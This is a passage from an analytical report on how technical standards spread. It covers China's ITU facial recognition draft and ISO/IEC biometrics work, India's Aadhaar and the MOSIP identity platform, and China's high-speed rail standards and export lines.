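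Chinese standards may spread more effectively through contracts. Tom Duesterberg of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Axios that China offers poorer countries equipment and money on condition that they use its standards. Seaman writes that China, alongside its work in ISO, also has a policy of signing agreements with individual countries to recognise each other's standards. A government that has accepted such terms has little need for an ITU standard, although UN approval might make the deal easier to defend at home.

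Commercial ties did not always produce support at the ITU either. In 2019 Huawei proposed "New IP", a more centralised design for the internet. China failed to persuade the ITU's Asian members to present it jointly, so Malaysia took the lead, according to ITIF. China also used technology projects in Africa to win support, but the United States, the EU and others defeated the proposal.

### Uses written into a standard

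Human rights lawyers argued that the ITU's draft facial recognition standard went beyond technical matters by setting out uses and data requirements, and so amounted to a policy recommendation. Axios gives MP3 as an example of a technical standard. It explains how to encode a sound file so that any device can play it, but does not cover what people may record. Humanitarian groups also feared that China would present ITU approval as UN endorsement of its products.

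ITIF replied that standards are voluntary. Even if the ITU had approved the text, any country, including the United States and Britain, could have refused to use it, and companies would then have had little reason to follow it. ITIF would rather have campaigners work on national laws, which decide how the police may use facial recognition.

This is a good argument about the United States and Britain, but the critics were mostly worried about other buyers. A government that wanted to search its cameras by ethnic group would have had no reason to refuse the standard. An ITU text could also have given such a government some legal protection under WTO rules, though only if the text counted as a relevant international standard and the government's aim was legitimate.

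The reply's stronger point is that the text would probably have made little difference. Surveillance systems don't need to work across borders as passports do. Grother notes in the 2025 plan that the market for standardised biometrics is much smaller than the overall biometrics market, and that governments which need to exchange data account for most of the standardised market. A city that buys its cameras, software and database from one supplier doesn't need a common format. Even so, a standard with a field for race might have made such fields seem normal to officials writing a tender.

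ITIF also claims that human rights concerns of this kind do not arise at ISO, IEC and their joint committees, but this overstates the difference. SC 37 has written an ISO/IEC standard for surveillance cameras, *Use of biometrics in video surveillance systems*. It includes advice on choosing images for watchlists, the sets of faces that a system looks for in a crowd, and on how large these lists can be.

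The advice on size has a technical basis, because false alarms increase with the number of comparisons. A passport gate compares one traveller with one photograph, while a surveillance system compares every passer-by with everyone on the list. If 50,000 people a day walk past the cameras and the list has 10,000 names, the system makes 500 million comparisons a day. Even if it wrongly matches two strangers only once in a million comparisons, it raises about 500 false alarms a day, which police need to know before they stop anyone.

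The ITU and ISO/IEC both wrote about police uses, but the more important difference is how they treated race. ISO/IEC's SC 37 has a project on measuring whether systems make more mistakes with some demographic groups than with others, so that buyers can detect such errors. The ITU draft treated race as a fact to store about each person.

The European Commission later initiated ISO/IEC 9868, an international standard on a similar subject, to support the EU's AI Act. It covers systems that capture and process people's biometrics without their awareness. SC 37 finished it in 24 months, which Grother calls four times faster than usual. Unlike China Telecom, the Commission had a law that created demand for the standard and a committee already experienced in the subject. China Telecom's draft also included uses that many governments would not endorse.

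### SC 37 and NIST's accuracy tests

SC 37 had 33 participating members in 2025, up from 28 in 2020, and had published 145 standards. The China Electronics Standardization Institute, a state body, runs the Chinese committee that contributes to SC 37's work. That committee covers methods from face and fingerprint recognition to body odour and electrocardiograms. In November 2025 China hosted the plenary of JTC 1, SC 37's parent committee, in Chengdu.

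There is less evidence that China leads SC 37's work. Grother remained chair in the 2025 plan, and Christoph Busch, a German researcher, led the group on data formats that year. In January 2026 SC 37 began a technical report on systems that combine palm prints and palm veins, according to DIN's *Implementation and operational considerations for palm print and vein fusion recognition systems* (2026). The Chinese committee lists palm prints among its subjects, but that alone does not show that China leads the project.

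China may have an opening in the next few years. Only 17 members took part in the January 2025 plenary, and many of the experts who wrote the early standards have reduced their involvement. Grother says would-be editors have much to learn about ISO's procedures, but Chinese engineers have had plenty of practice with them elsewhere.

NIST has a different kind of authority in biometrics, based on testing. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on the same sets of images and publishes the error rates. *NIST Quality Evaluations* (Grother, 2021) lists separate continuing tests for comparing two photographs, searching a database, detecting photographs that blend two faces, and judging image quality. NIST also published a study of demographic differences in December 2019, the same month Western media were discussing the ITU draft.

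NIST's work also contributes to the ISO and IEC standards. *SC37 report on Biometric Data Format and Related Standards* (Busch, 2025) lists NIST software as the reference implementation for the fingerprint image quality standard, the program developers can check their own against. The reference implementation for face image quality comes from Germany's information security agency, and Busch lists a NIST test report beside it.

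Chinese developers took the top five places in these tests in November 2018, according to China Daily's *Chinese AI teams win big in global facial recognition competition* (2018). The Shanghai company Yitu came first and second, SenseTime third and fourth, and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences fifth. Chinese state media celebrated this ranking by an American government agency, which suggests how much weight it carried. A Chinese supplier could show the result to foreign buyers as evidence of accuracy, whereas the ITU's approval of a list of requirements would not have shown that its product worked. However, NIST, rather than the Chinese developers, had chosen the images and the measures of error.

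## India's digital identity system: influence through software that others reuse

India built Aadhaar, the world's largest biometric system, on formats that ISO and IEC had already published, whereas China Telecom and ZTE wanted the ITU to approve a text based on what Chinese companies were already selling. Aadhaar gives each resident a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints, irises and photograph. India had issued more than 1.44 billion numbers by March 2026, including those of people who have since died, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. Banks, welfare offices and others used the system about 27 billion times in 2024–25 to check people's identities. A university in Bangalore later wrote free software on similar principles, the Modular Open Source Identity Platform (MOSIP), which other governments now use for their own identity systems.

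### Foreign formats for a billion people

The Indian government set up the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) in January 2009. Someone who registers under two names can claim two pensions, so UIDAI wanted to compare each new applicant's biometrics with those of everyone already enrolled. A committee of officials, bankers and academics had about three months to choose the standards. According to UIDAI's *Biometrics Design Standards For UID Applications* (2009), the committee chose ISO/IEC 19794, the SC 37 series for recording fingerprints, faces and irises, because many suppliers already supported it and it had the most evidence on how well different makers' equipment worked together.

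The committee mainly narrowed the ISO and IEC formats by choosing among permitted options, such as image resolution and compression. It also barred suppliers from replacing open data fields with proprietary ones. For irises, it worked from a November 2009 draft because SC 37 was still revising the 2005 text. An open format was especially useful for irises because patents had covered iris matching until shortly before.

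The committee was less certain that biometrics would work on this scale. The best systems elsewhere had detected 99 per cent of duplicates among up to 50 million people. After examining 250,000 fingerprints, nearly all from rural areas, the committee expected to detect at least 95 per cent among a billion. If 1 per cent of a billion applicants were duplicates, a system with 95 per cent detection would miss 500,000 of those 10 million. UIDAI therefore added both irises to the ten fingerprints and the photograph. A trial found that combining fingerprints with irises improved accuracy about tenfold. The committee also noted that cleaning fingers with a wet towel could improve accuracy more than a fraction of a percentage point gained from better software.

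India's role in SC 37 is harder to see. The Bureau of Indian Standards is a participating member, but the Indian biometric standards it lists are identical to ISO/IEC texts.

### Certification and purchasing

State governments and other registrars hired agencies to enrol people, and these agencies, rather than UIDAI, bought most of the scanners. UIDAI influenced the market by deciding which equipment qualified. Its *Aadhaar Technology & Architecture* (2014) explains that UIDAI published specifications and had devices tested, and that any certified scanner had to work with its enrolment software straight away. Manufacturers had to meet these specifications to get a share of a billion enrolments.

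In one case the committee went beyond existing standards. It required enrolment scanners to meet the FBI's specification, with 500 dots per inch and 200 shades of grey, but for checking one or two fingers in a bank or shop it created a new level, numbered 28, with 300 dots per inch and 12 shades. This cut the data for the same patch of skin to 18 per cent (0.6² × 0.5) and allowed cheap single-finger scanners that the FBI's specification did not cover. Later trials favoured better sensors, so level 28 may not have lasted, but it shows that a large buyer can create a product category by writing a requirement.

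UIDAI bought matching software from three companies and ran all three systems through the same interface, so it could drop one without stopping enrolment. It paid for each successful check instead of buying a licence in advance, and gave more work to the faster and more accurate systems. When one system found a duplicate, UIDAI used that case to test the other two. By 2014 it was adding about a million people a day to a database of 600 million, which required some 600 trillion comparisons daily.

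This volume also strengthened the ISO/IEC formats. BSI (2014), the British national standards body, reported that more than 400 million Indians had their iris patterns stored in ISO/IEC 19794-6 formats. But manufacturers also influenced UIDAI. UIDAI and the government's testing directorate published iris scanner specifications in 2013. By 2015 UIDAI was running a trial to update them, partly because companies had begun building biometric sensors into consumer devices.

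Most of the evidence on suppliers comes from UIDAI, which published its 2014 account to mark 600 million enrolments. This evidence supports the claim that certification created competition inside India. It is less clear whether manufacturers changed what they sold elsewhere.

### From Aadhaar to MOSIP

Other governments could not simply copy Aadhaar, because its engineers had designed it for Indian conditions. Many also found it hard to leave their existing suppliers. If a company stores fingerprints in a secret format, a government that changes supplier may have to register its population again. In 2018 the International Institute of Information Technology Bangalore launched MOSIP as an alternative, with support from Nandan Nilekani, UIDAI's first chairman. It has separate modules for enrolling people, issuing credentials and checking identities, and its open-source licence lets any government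 use and change the code for free.

Philanthropies have paid for most of MOSIP's work. By 2022 the Gates Foundation had given $10 million, the Omidyar Network $4 million and India's Pratiksha Trust $1 million, according to Biometric Update's *MOSIP’s growth examined as Asian digital identity schemes expand in reach, applications*. Tata Trusts and the Norwegian aid agency Norad also contributed. Biometric Update's *Understanding MOSIP* (2026) puts the initial funding at about $28 million and the annual budget at $5 million to $7 million. Two current Gates grants, together worth more than $28 million, run until 2028 and 2029. The Indian government is not among the key funders listed.

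A country usually starts with a free pilot lasting three or four months, in which it registers two or three thousand people. MOSIP's commercial partners supply sample scanners and software licences. Most countries that finished a pilot have gone on towards a full system, which needs much more money, often from development banks. The World Bank's project for Ethiopia's identity system is worth $350 million.

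MOSIP (2025) gave this count at the end of 2025:

| Stage | Number | Africa | Asia and the Pacific | Latin America and the Caribbean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National rollout | 14 | Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Morocco, Niger, Nigeria, São Tomé and Príncipe, Togo, Uganda, Zambia | Cambodia, Philippines, Sri Lanka, Tonga | Saint Vincent and the Grenadines |
| Pilot completed | 7 | Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea, Lesotho, Sierra Leone | None | Bolivia, Mexico, Peru |
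| Pilot in progress | 8 | Benin, Congo, The Gambia, Madagascar, Senegal, South Africa | None | Belize, Trinidad and Tobago |

By late 2026 MOSIP counted 33 "country engagements" on its website. These totals need the same caution as China's and South Korea's official counts. The review that lists Burkina Faso and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines among the national rollouts also describes both as new, early-stage engagements.

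Registrations are a better measure of use, and they are heavily concentrated in a few countries. MOSIP put the total at 185 million in May 2026. Officials reported about 32 million in Ethiopia, 28 million in Uganda and 23 million in Morocco. The Philippines, MOSIP's largest rollout, has registered more than 90 per cent of its residents, so these four countries probably account for nearly all registrations. That could change, because Nigeria is moving the records of 124 million people to a MOSIP-based system.

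### What the platform decided for Uganda

Uganda already had a national identity system from a private supplier. Rosemary Kisembo, who heads the country's registration authority, told Biometric Update that it was a good system but became very hard to change or expand after the contract ended. Uganda signed an agreement with IIIT Bangalore in May 2023. The old equipment was so fragile that engineers spent about three months copying the data to a temporary store before starting the migration. By 2026 they had moved an estimated 28 million records.

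Governments that use MOSIP choose the company that installs the system, the matching software, the scanners and the types of biometrics, but MOSIP's design already fixes how these parts fit together. Biometric data follow ISO/IEC 19794, and people log in to services through OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, protocols that many websites also use. Scanners communicate with the software through MOSIP's own interface. MOSIP also sets the tests for suppliers on its recommended list. Most of these tests begin with self-certification, while stricter certificates require a laboratory that MOSIP has accredited. The first such laboratory was BixeLab in Australia.

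Uganda made its largest changes to the data and the legal rules. MOSIP comes with 10 fields for personal details, and Uganda uses up to 150. By default the software gives the same kind of number to everyone living in the country. Uganda's constitution distinguishes citizens from others, so the country's engineers added a module that checks which rules apply to an applicant and issues different kinds of number to citizens and foreigners. Officials review the applications that fail the automatic check.

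Countries that adopt open code still depend partly on the people who maintain it. Morocco wants to add facial recognition, but must first move to a later version of MOSIP. Yodahe Zemichael, who runs Ethiopia's programme, describes open-source software as "free to license," not "free to run". Ethiopia did much of the work in-house, and its engineers adapted the system to the Amharic language and calendar.

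### The device interface at IEEE

MOSIP's scanner interface is closer to becoming a formal standard than any other part of the system. ISO/IEC 19794 describes the finished record of a fingerprint, but software also has to find a scanner, identify its capabilities, request an image and verify that the device is genuine. MOSIP wrote an interface for these steps in 2019, and suppliers adopted it without waiting for a standards body. In 2022 the scanner maker Integrated Biometrics tested its full range of contact fingerprint devices against the interface, as reported in Biometric Update's *Integrated Biometrics completes compliance testing to MOSIP security standard*.

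The formal work went to IEEE rather than to SC 37, where India has a vote. According to MOSIP's *Standards & Interoperability*, its interface led to IEEE project P3167. IEEE authorised the project on 13 May 2022, and Ramesh Narayanan, MOSIP's technology chief, chairs the working group. IEEE's *Standard for Secure Biometrics Device Interface* still listed the project as active in October 2026, and it was not among the standards that IEEE (2026) approved between June and September. Under current ISO and IEC rules, a project that had taken this long to reach its final ballot would have lapsed, even with the one extension allowed. The IEEE version may have become less urgent because suppliers can already build to MOSIP's text.

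MOSIP has had a quicker result with Claim 169, a format for the QR code on an identity card. The code contains a small photograph and a few personal details, digitally signed by the issuing authority, so an official can check the card without an internet connection. The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which keeps the lists of codes that internet software relies on, has registered the format under a recognised number, but MOSIP still writes the specification. A third text, on sharing credentials between phones over Bluetooth, is a draft that MOSIP's developers and others are already using. Its backers have proposed it to the OpenID Foundation, an industry body for login standards.

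### Failed matches, privacy and the Supreme Court

A fingerprint system sometimes rejects the right person, especially if manual work or age has worn down their fingerprints. In the data that UIDAI's committee analysed in 2009, 2 to 5 per cent of people had no biometric record, which the committee blamed on poor procedures. Aadhaar handled 27 billion checks in 2024–25. If half of them used biometrics and 1 per cent of those wrongly failed, that would be 135 million failures. Many people would succeed at a second attempt, but others could go home without their grain ration or pension.

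UIDAI allows people with missing fingers or eyes to enrol if a supervisor approves the exception. For later checks, it has advised organisations to scan two fingers, allow several attempts and offer another way to prove identity. This is reasonable where staff follow the advice, but it does little for someone whose ration shop has no backup. Morocco avoids the problem by sending people one-time passcodes, though that requires access to a phone.

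Some people may also never get a number. Liang (2026), in *Asia-Pacific digital identity rollout reveals widening regional divide*, reports concern that digital identity systems could deepen the exclusion of stateless people. MOSIP's default of registering every resident would reduce that risk, but governments can change it, as Uganda showed. Ethiopia has begun adding 77,000 refugees and asylum-seekers in Addis Ababa to its MOSIP-based system.

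Privacy critics object that a single number used everywhere lets the state connect previously separate records of a person's life. UIDAI replies that Aadhaar collects no data on caste or income, normally returns only a yes or no to an identity check, and does not record what the check was for. But UIDAI does record which organisation requested each check and when, and years of such records could reveal a great deal. India had no general data protection law until 2023, so UIDAI wrote many of its own safeguards.

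In September 2018 the Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar by four votes to one but limited its use. The government could require the number for welfare benefits and tax returns, but not for bank accounts, mobile phones or school admission. The court struck down a provision that had let private companies demand the number, and cut how long UIDAI could keep authentication records from five years to six months. Justice D. Y. Chandrachud, dissenting, would have struck down the whole law. In 2019 Parliament let banks and telephone companies use Aadhaar again if customers agreed.

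A government that installs MOSIP gets its encryption and consent features but none of these limits, so it must supply its own courts and privacy law. MOSIP assessed itself against a United Nations framework of safeguards and found that it met more than 30 of the 43 recommendations for technology providers. That is a respectable score, but not the full alignment reported in the headline of Biometric Update's *MOSIP says fully aligned with UNDP’s DPI safeguards initiative*.

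### Whether spreading software counts as making standards

MOSIP's scanner interface is arguably a de facto standard among its users. More than 80 technology suppliers had joined MOSIP's marketplace by May 2026, and governments on several continents had chosen the platform, though development loans helped some of them pay for it. By contrast, 5Gi, India's rural 5G standard, had the ITU's approval but no users abroad.

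However, MOSIP mostly spreads standards that other bodies wrote. Its biometric formats come from ISO and IEC, and its login protocols come from internet standards groups. MOSIP influences the use of these standards by choosing which ones to include. A ministry that installs MOSIP accepts the whole set at once, probably without debating each standard, and so gives the bodies that wrote them more users. Adopters can also rewrite the code. If many do so as freely as Uganda, their systems may lose some of the compatibility that a standard is supposed to provide.

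How much of this influence belongs to the Indian state is also debatable. A university runs MOSIP, mostly with charitable money, but the Indian government supplied the model, Aadhaar, and uses identity technology in its diplomacy. *From physical infrastructure to digital rails* (Singal, 2026) presents Sri Lanka's MOSIP-based identity project as a way for India to build regional influence. India also has competitors. *Public sector joins digital identity export market as countries package DPI capacity* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that Ethiopia and Pakistan are exporting their expertise, and that Liberia and Zambia have signed agreements to learn from Ethiopia, itself a MOSIP adopter.

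India therefore still mostly follows biometric format standards written elsewhere, but one of its universities has written an interface that suppliers in other countries build to. The interface's future depends partly on funding, and the Gates Foundation has signalled that it will reduce some of its related funding by 2030. MOSIP's managers hope that commercial installers will then bring in new countries, as they have begun to do in Tonga and in Trinidad and Tobago.

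## China's high-speed rail: from imported trains to international rail standards

India's identity authority used its buying power to make suppliers follow open formats, while China's Ministry of Railways used its own to acquire suppliers' technology. In 2004 and 2005 the ministry ordered high-speed trains from Canadian, French, Japanese and German companies on condition that the companies taught Chinese factories to build them. By 2017 those factories were making a train to mostly Chinese standards. China's railway operator now says that the country has led all 13 "system-level" high-speed standards of the International Union of Railways (UIC), the association of railway companies.

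### Orders in exchange for technology

In 2003 the State Council, China's cabinet, decided to build a high-speed line from Beijing to Shanghai, but Chinese companies could not yet supply what it needed. A railway ministry official later said that catching up unaided might have taken more than ten years. On 17 June 2004 the ministry therefore invited bids for trains capable of 200 kilometres an hour. According to *Chinese High Speed Rail Leapfrog Development* (Barrett, 2014), a foreign company had to sign a technology transfer agreement with a Chinese manufacturer before it could bid. The trains had to carry a Chinese brand, and the Chinese manufacturer had to be able to continue without its foreign partner. The State Council also required foreign companies to hand over later improvements.

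Four groups competed, so the ministry could play them off against each other. Siemens asked for 350 million yuan per train plus €390 million for the technology, left as many as 50 points of the tender unanswered, and lost. Kawasaki charged 9.3 billion yuan for 60 trains, or 155 million each, though its train was slower than the one Siemens offered. Siemens returned in 2005 with lower prices and a full transfer of technology, and won an order for faster trains. Two other Japanese manufacturers, Hitachi and Nippon Sharyo, refused to sell their technology.

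The dollar prices below come from two 2004 Progressive Railroading articles, *Chinese railway ministry awards ALSTOM contracts worth more than $1 billion* and *Bombardier-led joint venture obtains trainset order from China's Ministry of Railways*.

| Supplier | Original train | Chinese name | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombardier (Canada) | Regina | CRH1A | 20 trains for $424 million in October 2004; 40 in all |
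| Alstom (France) | New Pendolino | CRH5 | 60 trains for $765 million in October 2004 |
| Kawasaki (Japan) | E2 Shinkansen | CRH2A | 60 trains for 9.3 billion yuan in October 2004 |
| Siemens (Germany) | ICE3 | CRH3C | 60 trains in November 2005 |

The contracts built up Chinese skills in stages. Alstom and Kawasaki each delivered three finished trains and six kits for Chinese workers to assemble. Chinese factories built the other 51 in each order. According to Fondazione Italia Cina (2011), Alstom's contract covered seven key technologies, which the company taught to different factories. One in Changchun learned to make the body and the bogies, the frames that hold the wheels. Sifang in Qingdao took on the control systems, and Yongji in Xi'an took on the motors and converters. In Alstom's last batch, 65 per cent of the content was Chinese.

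ITIF's *Heading Off Track* (2021) objects that buyers of large rail systems often require local production, but not technology transfer. Foreign companies could have refused, as Hitachi did, but they would have given up the world's fastest-growing rail market to a rival. Some seemed content with the terms. The head of Bombardier's Chinese business said in 2007 that the company would transfer whatever the Chinese market needed.

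### What Chinese engineers did with it

In February 2008 the science and railway ministries agreed to develop trains that could run at 350 kilometres an hour or more, secure Chinese intellectual property in them, and export the technology. The science ministry put nearly 10 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) into the work, which involved 25 universities, 11 research institutes and 51 national laboratories and engineering centres. That year CSR, the state manufacturer that owned Sifang, ended its partnership with Kawasaki and developed further versions of the Japanese train by itself. It then designed the CRH380A, with a top speed of 380 kilometres an hour, for the Beijing–Shanghai line.

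Lin, Qin and Xie (2021), in *Does foreign technology transfer spur domestic innovation?*, found that the transfer led other firms in the same cities to innovate, including firms outside the railway industry. In an earlier summary on the LSE's business blog, they reported that patent applications rose by 42 per cent after 2004 in the cities and fields that received the technology. The increase was 20 per cent when they left out the two state train makers and their suppliers. Unrelated firms gained only in cities whose universities had already done research in relevant fields. A patent application is weak evidence of a useful invention, and the ministry presumably chose its stronger factories to receive the technology. Still, the pattern suggests that what China gained from the contracts depended heavily on its existing engineering base.

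### The dispute with Kawasaki

By mid-2011 China had filed 21 international patent applications for train assembly, bodies and bogies, seeking protection in the United States, Brazil, Europe, Russia and Japan. Kawasaki's chairman, Tadaharu Ohashi, threatened legal action if the patents broke its contracts with the Chinese side. In *Did China steal Japan's high-speed train?* (Fitzpatrick, 2013), a Kawasaki manager who had worked on the project said the licence allowed China to use the technology only at home. By then Chinese manufacturers were offering trains abroad at about half the Japanese price.

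The railway ministry replied that Chinese engineers had developed everything in the patent applications independently. In CNIPA's *Rail Patents 'Do Not Violate IPR'*, the ministry's spokesman, Wang Yongping, compared the CRH380A with the CRH2, the train Kawasaki had helped to build. He said the newer train was much faster, met over 15 per cent less air resistance at the front, and scored 0.13 on a measure of derailment risk, compared with 0.73 for the CRH2. Wang added that Japan had once built on European railway technology in the same way.

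These figures support China's claim to have improved the train, but they do not refute Kawasaki's main complaint. An improved train can still contain licensed technology, and a patent on an improvement does not entitle its owner to use the underlying invention. CSR's right to export such a train depended on the wording of a private contract. Kawasaki planned to sue but backed down, and no court decided the matter. In China Daily's *IPR fears won't derail bullet train exports* (2013), a Chinese vice-minister said that Chinese companies had paid for the transfer and that Kawasaki "should have sued" if it believed its own accusation. Kawasaki may have had a weak case, or it may have expected little from a long lawsuit against a customer's government.

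The other suppliers' accounts also need caution. Alstom's chief executive, Patrick Kron, said in 2011 that his company, unlike Siemens and Kawasaki, had avoided giving away key technology in China, but its 2004 contract had promised to transfer seven key technologies. Kron may have meant that Alstom kept back its faster TGV, since the Chinese order was based on a slower Italian train.

### Fuxing: one standard for several factories

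Buying from four suppliers left China with four incompatible families of trains, whose driving positions and number of seats per car differed. *China Shows Off New Generation of High-Speed Train* (Wu, 2017) reports that the railway could have trouble finding a suitable replacement if a train broke down. Chinese engineers began designing a common train, the Fuxing, in 2012, and it entered service in June 2017.

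The railway specified the parts of the train that had to match. Drivers use the same controls in every Fuxing of a given type, and suppliers make components to common requirements. Trains from different factories can run coupled together and rescue one another. *CR-Fuxing high-speed EMU series* (2023), by Lu, Zhang and Zhao, who work for Chinese state research bodies, gives a total of 1,191 Fuxing trains in service at the end of 2022.

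Interchangeable trains normally also let a buyer switch between competing makers. China gained less of this benefit because the government merged its two train manufacturers into one company, CRRC, which ITIF says has about 95 per cent of the country's high-speed market.

Wu gives the best-known figure about the Fuxing, 84 per cent, as the share of "home-made standardized designs", while Lu and colleagues explain that it is the Chinese share of the 254 most important standards for the train, or about 213 documents. The figure therefore measures who issued the standards, not where the ideas or parts came from. Thousands of Chinese standards reproduce ISO or IEC texts, and the basic version of the Fuxing links its on-board computers through two data networks that European manufacturers had developed and the IEC had standardised. China had written its own train's specification but still drew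 on international work to do so.

### Chinese-led texts at the UIC

The UIC has about 200 member railways and 118 working groups. It has been replacing its roughly 700 old leaflets with about 300 International Railway Solutions (IRS), according to Chavanel (2020), the UIC's director for the rail system. China brought unmatched experience to this work, with more than 40,000 kilometres of high-speed line by the end of 2021, over two-thirds of the world total. Huo Baoshi, a Chinese railway expert, chaired the UIC's committee on intercity and high-speed trains.

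That committee produced a series on planning and designing a complete high-speed railway. UIC's *Implementation of a high-speed railway, feasibility phase* (2020) is a guide to judging whether a proposed line makes technical and economic sense. Texts on the design of signalling, infrastructure and power supply followed in 2021 and 2022, and one on how these systems connect came out in May 2024.

Chinese experts led the drafting, but other countries' railways took part. Huo (2021), in *Joint efforts to promote IRS for high-speed rail*, thanks experts from the French, German, Japanese, Spanish and Swedish railways for their help with the feasibility guide. SESEC reported that the texts on infrastructure and power supply took four years and involved more than 20 foreign experts.

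*The UIC Standard Design of High-Speed Railway-Infrastructure, Led and Formulated by China* (2022), from China's railway regulator, the National Railway Administration, lists Chinese contributions to the infrastructure standard. They include China's model of the load that a train places on a bridge, its classes of material for the earth bed under the track, its values for the minimum curve radius and the distance between tracks, and CRTS III, a Chinese type of track that rests on concrete slabs instead of loose stone. These details matter commercially because an engineer who follows the standard will design a line that Chinese contractors already know how to build.

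### Did China lead all 13?

The reported number of Chinese-led high-speed standards has changed over time. SESEC reported 11 in 2022. Compass Lexecon's paper gives 13 in one passage and 12 in another, and China Daily's *The 12th World Congress on High-Speed Rail Was Held in Beijing*, a press release from July 2025, gives 13. An increase is plausible because the UIC published at least one more text in the series in 2024, but all these counts appear to come from Chinese railway organisations.

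The word "all" in this claim depends on the term "system-level", which the UIC's catalogue does not use for the texts on infrastructure and design interfaces. The claim seems to cover documents about a high-speed railway as a whole and to exclude the many UIC texts on particular parts of trains, tracks and operations. According to Compass Lexecon's slides, China has developed 31 UIC standards, 18 of which had been published, so even China's own list is longer than 13. Huo's chairmanship and the UIC's awards for the series make it plausible that Chinese experts led this group of documents. That is a real achievement, but a smaller one than leading all the UIC's high-speed rail standards.

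The documents are also advisory. *International Railway Solutions* (UIC, 2018) calls them "voluntary solutions", and UIC (2020) calls them "voluntary standards-like products". *Design of a high speed railway* (UIC, 2022), the catalogue entry for the infrastructure text, describes the contents as "guidelines". The text covers 14 subjects, from bridges and tunnels to environmental protection, in 98 pages. An engineer would need far more detailed standards to build a line, and a government can ignore the guide when it writes a tender.

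A UIC text can still become binding if a law or contract refers to it. In the European system, as Chavanel describes it, the EU's technical specifications for interoperability (TSIs) and national rules are mandatory, while the more detailed European standards are mostly voluntary. A UIC document is compulsory only where a TSI or national rule quotes it, although railway companies may adopt it as an internal requirement. Old UIC leaflets fed into the TSIs, and the Chinese-led texts could one day have a similar influence, especially in countries without their own high-speed rules. For now, the more certain benefit is to China's reputation. Huo told China Daily in 2022 that the work would help China's railways to "go out", the official phrase for expansion abroad.

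### A smaller share at ISO and IEC

China's share of the leadership is much lower at ISO. The committee on railway applications, TC 269, had published 35 standards by March 2024, and China had led work on six of them, or 17 per cent. It led seven of the 28 projects then under way, or 25 per cent. Compass Lexecon's paper cites these figures from China's railway regulator and adds that China took part in all the others. A Chinese expert chaired the subcommittee on trains, and China held the secretariat of the subcommittee on infrastructure, a role that rotates every three years.

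The IEC's committee for electric railway equipment, TC 9, is older, and there is less evidence that China leads its work. Around 2023 the trade website Seetao reported that China would lead a group of experts from Canada, France, Britain, Japan, Russia and Switzerland in drafting a standard for electrified railways over three to five years. The group would include engineers from countries whose manufacturers compete with China's.

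Chinese officials prefer a broader figure of more than 300 UIC, ISO and IEC projects, which counts every project China contributed to. The effort is still growing, and *Nation drives global rail innovation ambitions* (Luo, 2025) reports the creation of a committee to bring Chinese railway standards into international ones and align them with those of selected countries.

### Jakarta–Bandung and Budapest–Belgrade

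Export contracts are a better test of whether others use Chinese standards. Chinese state companies helped build both lines below, and Chinese state banks lent much of the money.

| | Jakarta–Bandung | Budapest–Belgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 142 km | 350 km, of which 158.6 km in Hungary |
| Top speed | 350 km/h | 160 km/h in Hungary |
| Cost | $7.3 billion | About $2 billion for the Hungarian section at the contract price |
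| Signalling | Chinese | European |
| Opening | October 2023 | In Hungary, freight since February 2026; passenger trains to Belgrade planned for December 2026 |

In 2015, Indonesia chose China over Japan to build its first high-speed railway, largely because the Chinese offer required no money or guarantee from the Indonesian state. The offer included Chinese technology, and China Daily (2022) called the line China's first railway project abroad "to fully adopt Chinese technologies and standards". The word "fully" is hard to verify, but Compass Lexecon lists the main systems, which are track design, signalling and trains from the Fuxing family. Indonesia had no other high-speed railway whose rules the new line had to match, and trains from its other railways could not have used the line anyway because they run on narrower track.

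The project's financing has gone less well than its engineering. In August 2026 Indonesia's finance minister said that the government would take over a 60 per cent stake in the operating company (The Straits Times, *Indonesia government to take over state firm’s stake*, 2026). The debt plan sets payments at $56 million a year (Antara News, *RI Govt restructures Whoosh debt to US$56 million annual installments*, 2026) and lets Indonesia spread them over up to 80 years (Siswanto and Masitoh, *Cicilan Utang Whoosh Rp 1 Triliun*, 2026). Officials hope to complete the restructuring in early 2027.

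The contractors in Hungary had to follow European rules. The EU passed a directive on the interoperability of high-speed railways in 1996 and issued its first infrastructure specification in 2002 (European Commission, 2008). It has since extended the approach to ordinary lines. The aim is to let trains run from one member state into another without changing locomotives, which requires trains and tracks to use the same signalling.

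The common system is the European Train Control System (ETCS). Beacons between the rails, and on many lines a radio link, send an onboard computer the speed limit and the distance the train may travel. The computer calculates when the train must slow down and brakes if the driver does not. A train without compatible equipment cannot read the signals, so a Chinese system would have kept most European trains off the line or forced their owners to install extra equipment.

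When engineers finished testing ETCS on the Hungarian section of the Budapest-Belgrade railway in October 2026, Hungary's transport minister, David Vitezy, called a working system a condition for passenger service (Xinhua, *ETCS testing completed on Hungarian section of Budapest-Belgrade railway*, 2026). Freight trains had been using the section since 27 February. Contractors still had to adjust the track, so signalling was only one cause of the wait. International passenger trains should start on 13 December (Lapers, *updt • Belgrade*, 2026). Serbia is outside the EU, but it has agreed by treaty to adopt EU transport rules, and a line that crosses into Hungary would be much less useful if the two countries' signalling differed.

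Xinhua fairly describes the project as the first to align Chinese railway technology with EU interoperability standards, so China followed the standards in this case. Chinese companies may still benefit, because experience with European approval should help them bid for other work in the EU.

### Where contracts carry standards and where they stop

Hungary did not adopt Chinese signalling despite a Chinese loan. Compass Lexecon reports that the high-speed line linking China and Thailand follows Chinese standards, although Thailand is paying for it. The lender therefore seems to matter less than the rules that already apply to the line and the authority that can refuse permission to run trains. In Hungary, that authority had detailed EU requirements to enforce. Indonesia and Thailand were building their first high-speed lines, and the Chinese side's design supplied the standards they lacked.

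Compass Lexecon also cites railways in Kenya and Angola as using Chinese high-speed standards. Neither is a high-speed line, but both show that Chinese contractors bring their own standards to countries with few competing ones.

The UIC texts did not affect the original choice of standards for either Jakarta–Bandung or Budapest–Belgrade, because governments had agreed on both projects by 2015, five years before the feasibility guide appeared. China gained influence through contracts before it did so in the committee, and its engineers could draw on experience from those contracts when they wrote the guides.

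Once a line is running, its standards are expensive to replace. Indonesia has considered extending the railway from Bandung to Surabaya. If passengers are to travel through without changing trains, the extension will need compatible signalling, power supply and platforms, which would give a Chinese supplier an advantage even in an open tender. But The Jakarta Post's *Whoosh's mounting financial burden is now govt's problem* (2026) questions extending a line that does not yet cover its costs. The generous financing that brought Chinese standards to Java also left a debt that may stop them from spreading further across the island.

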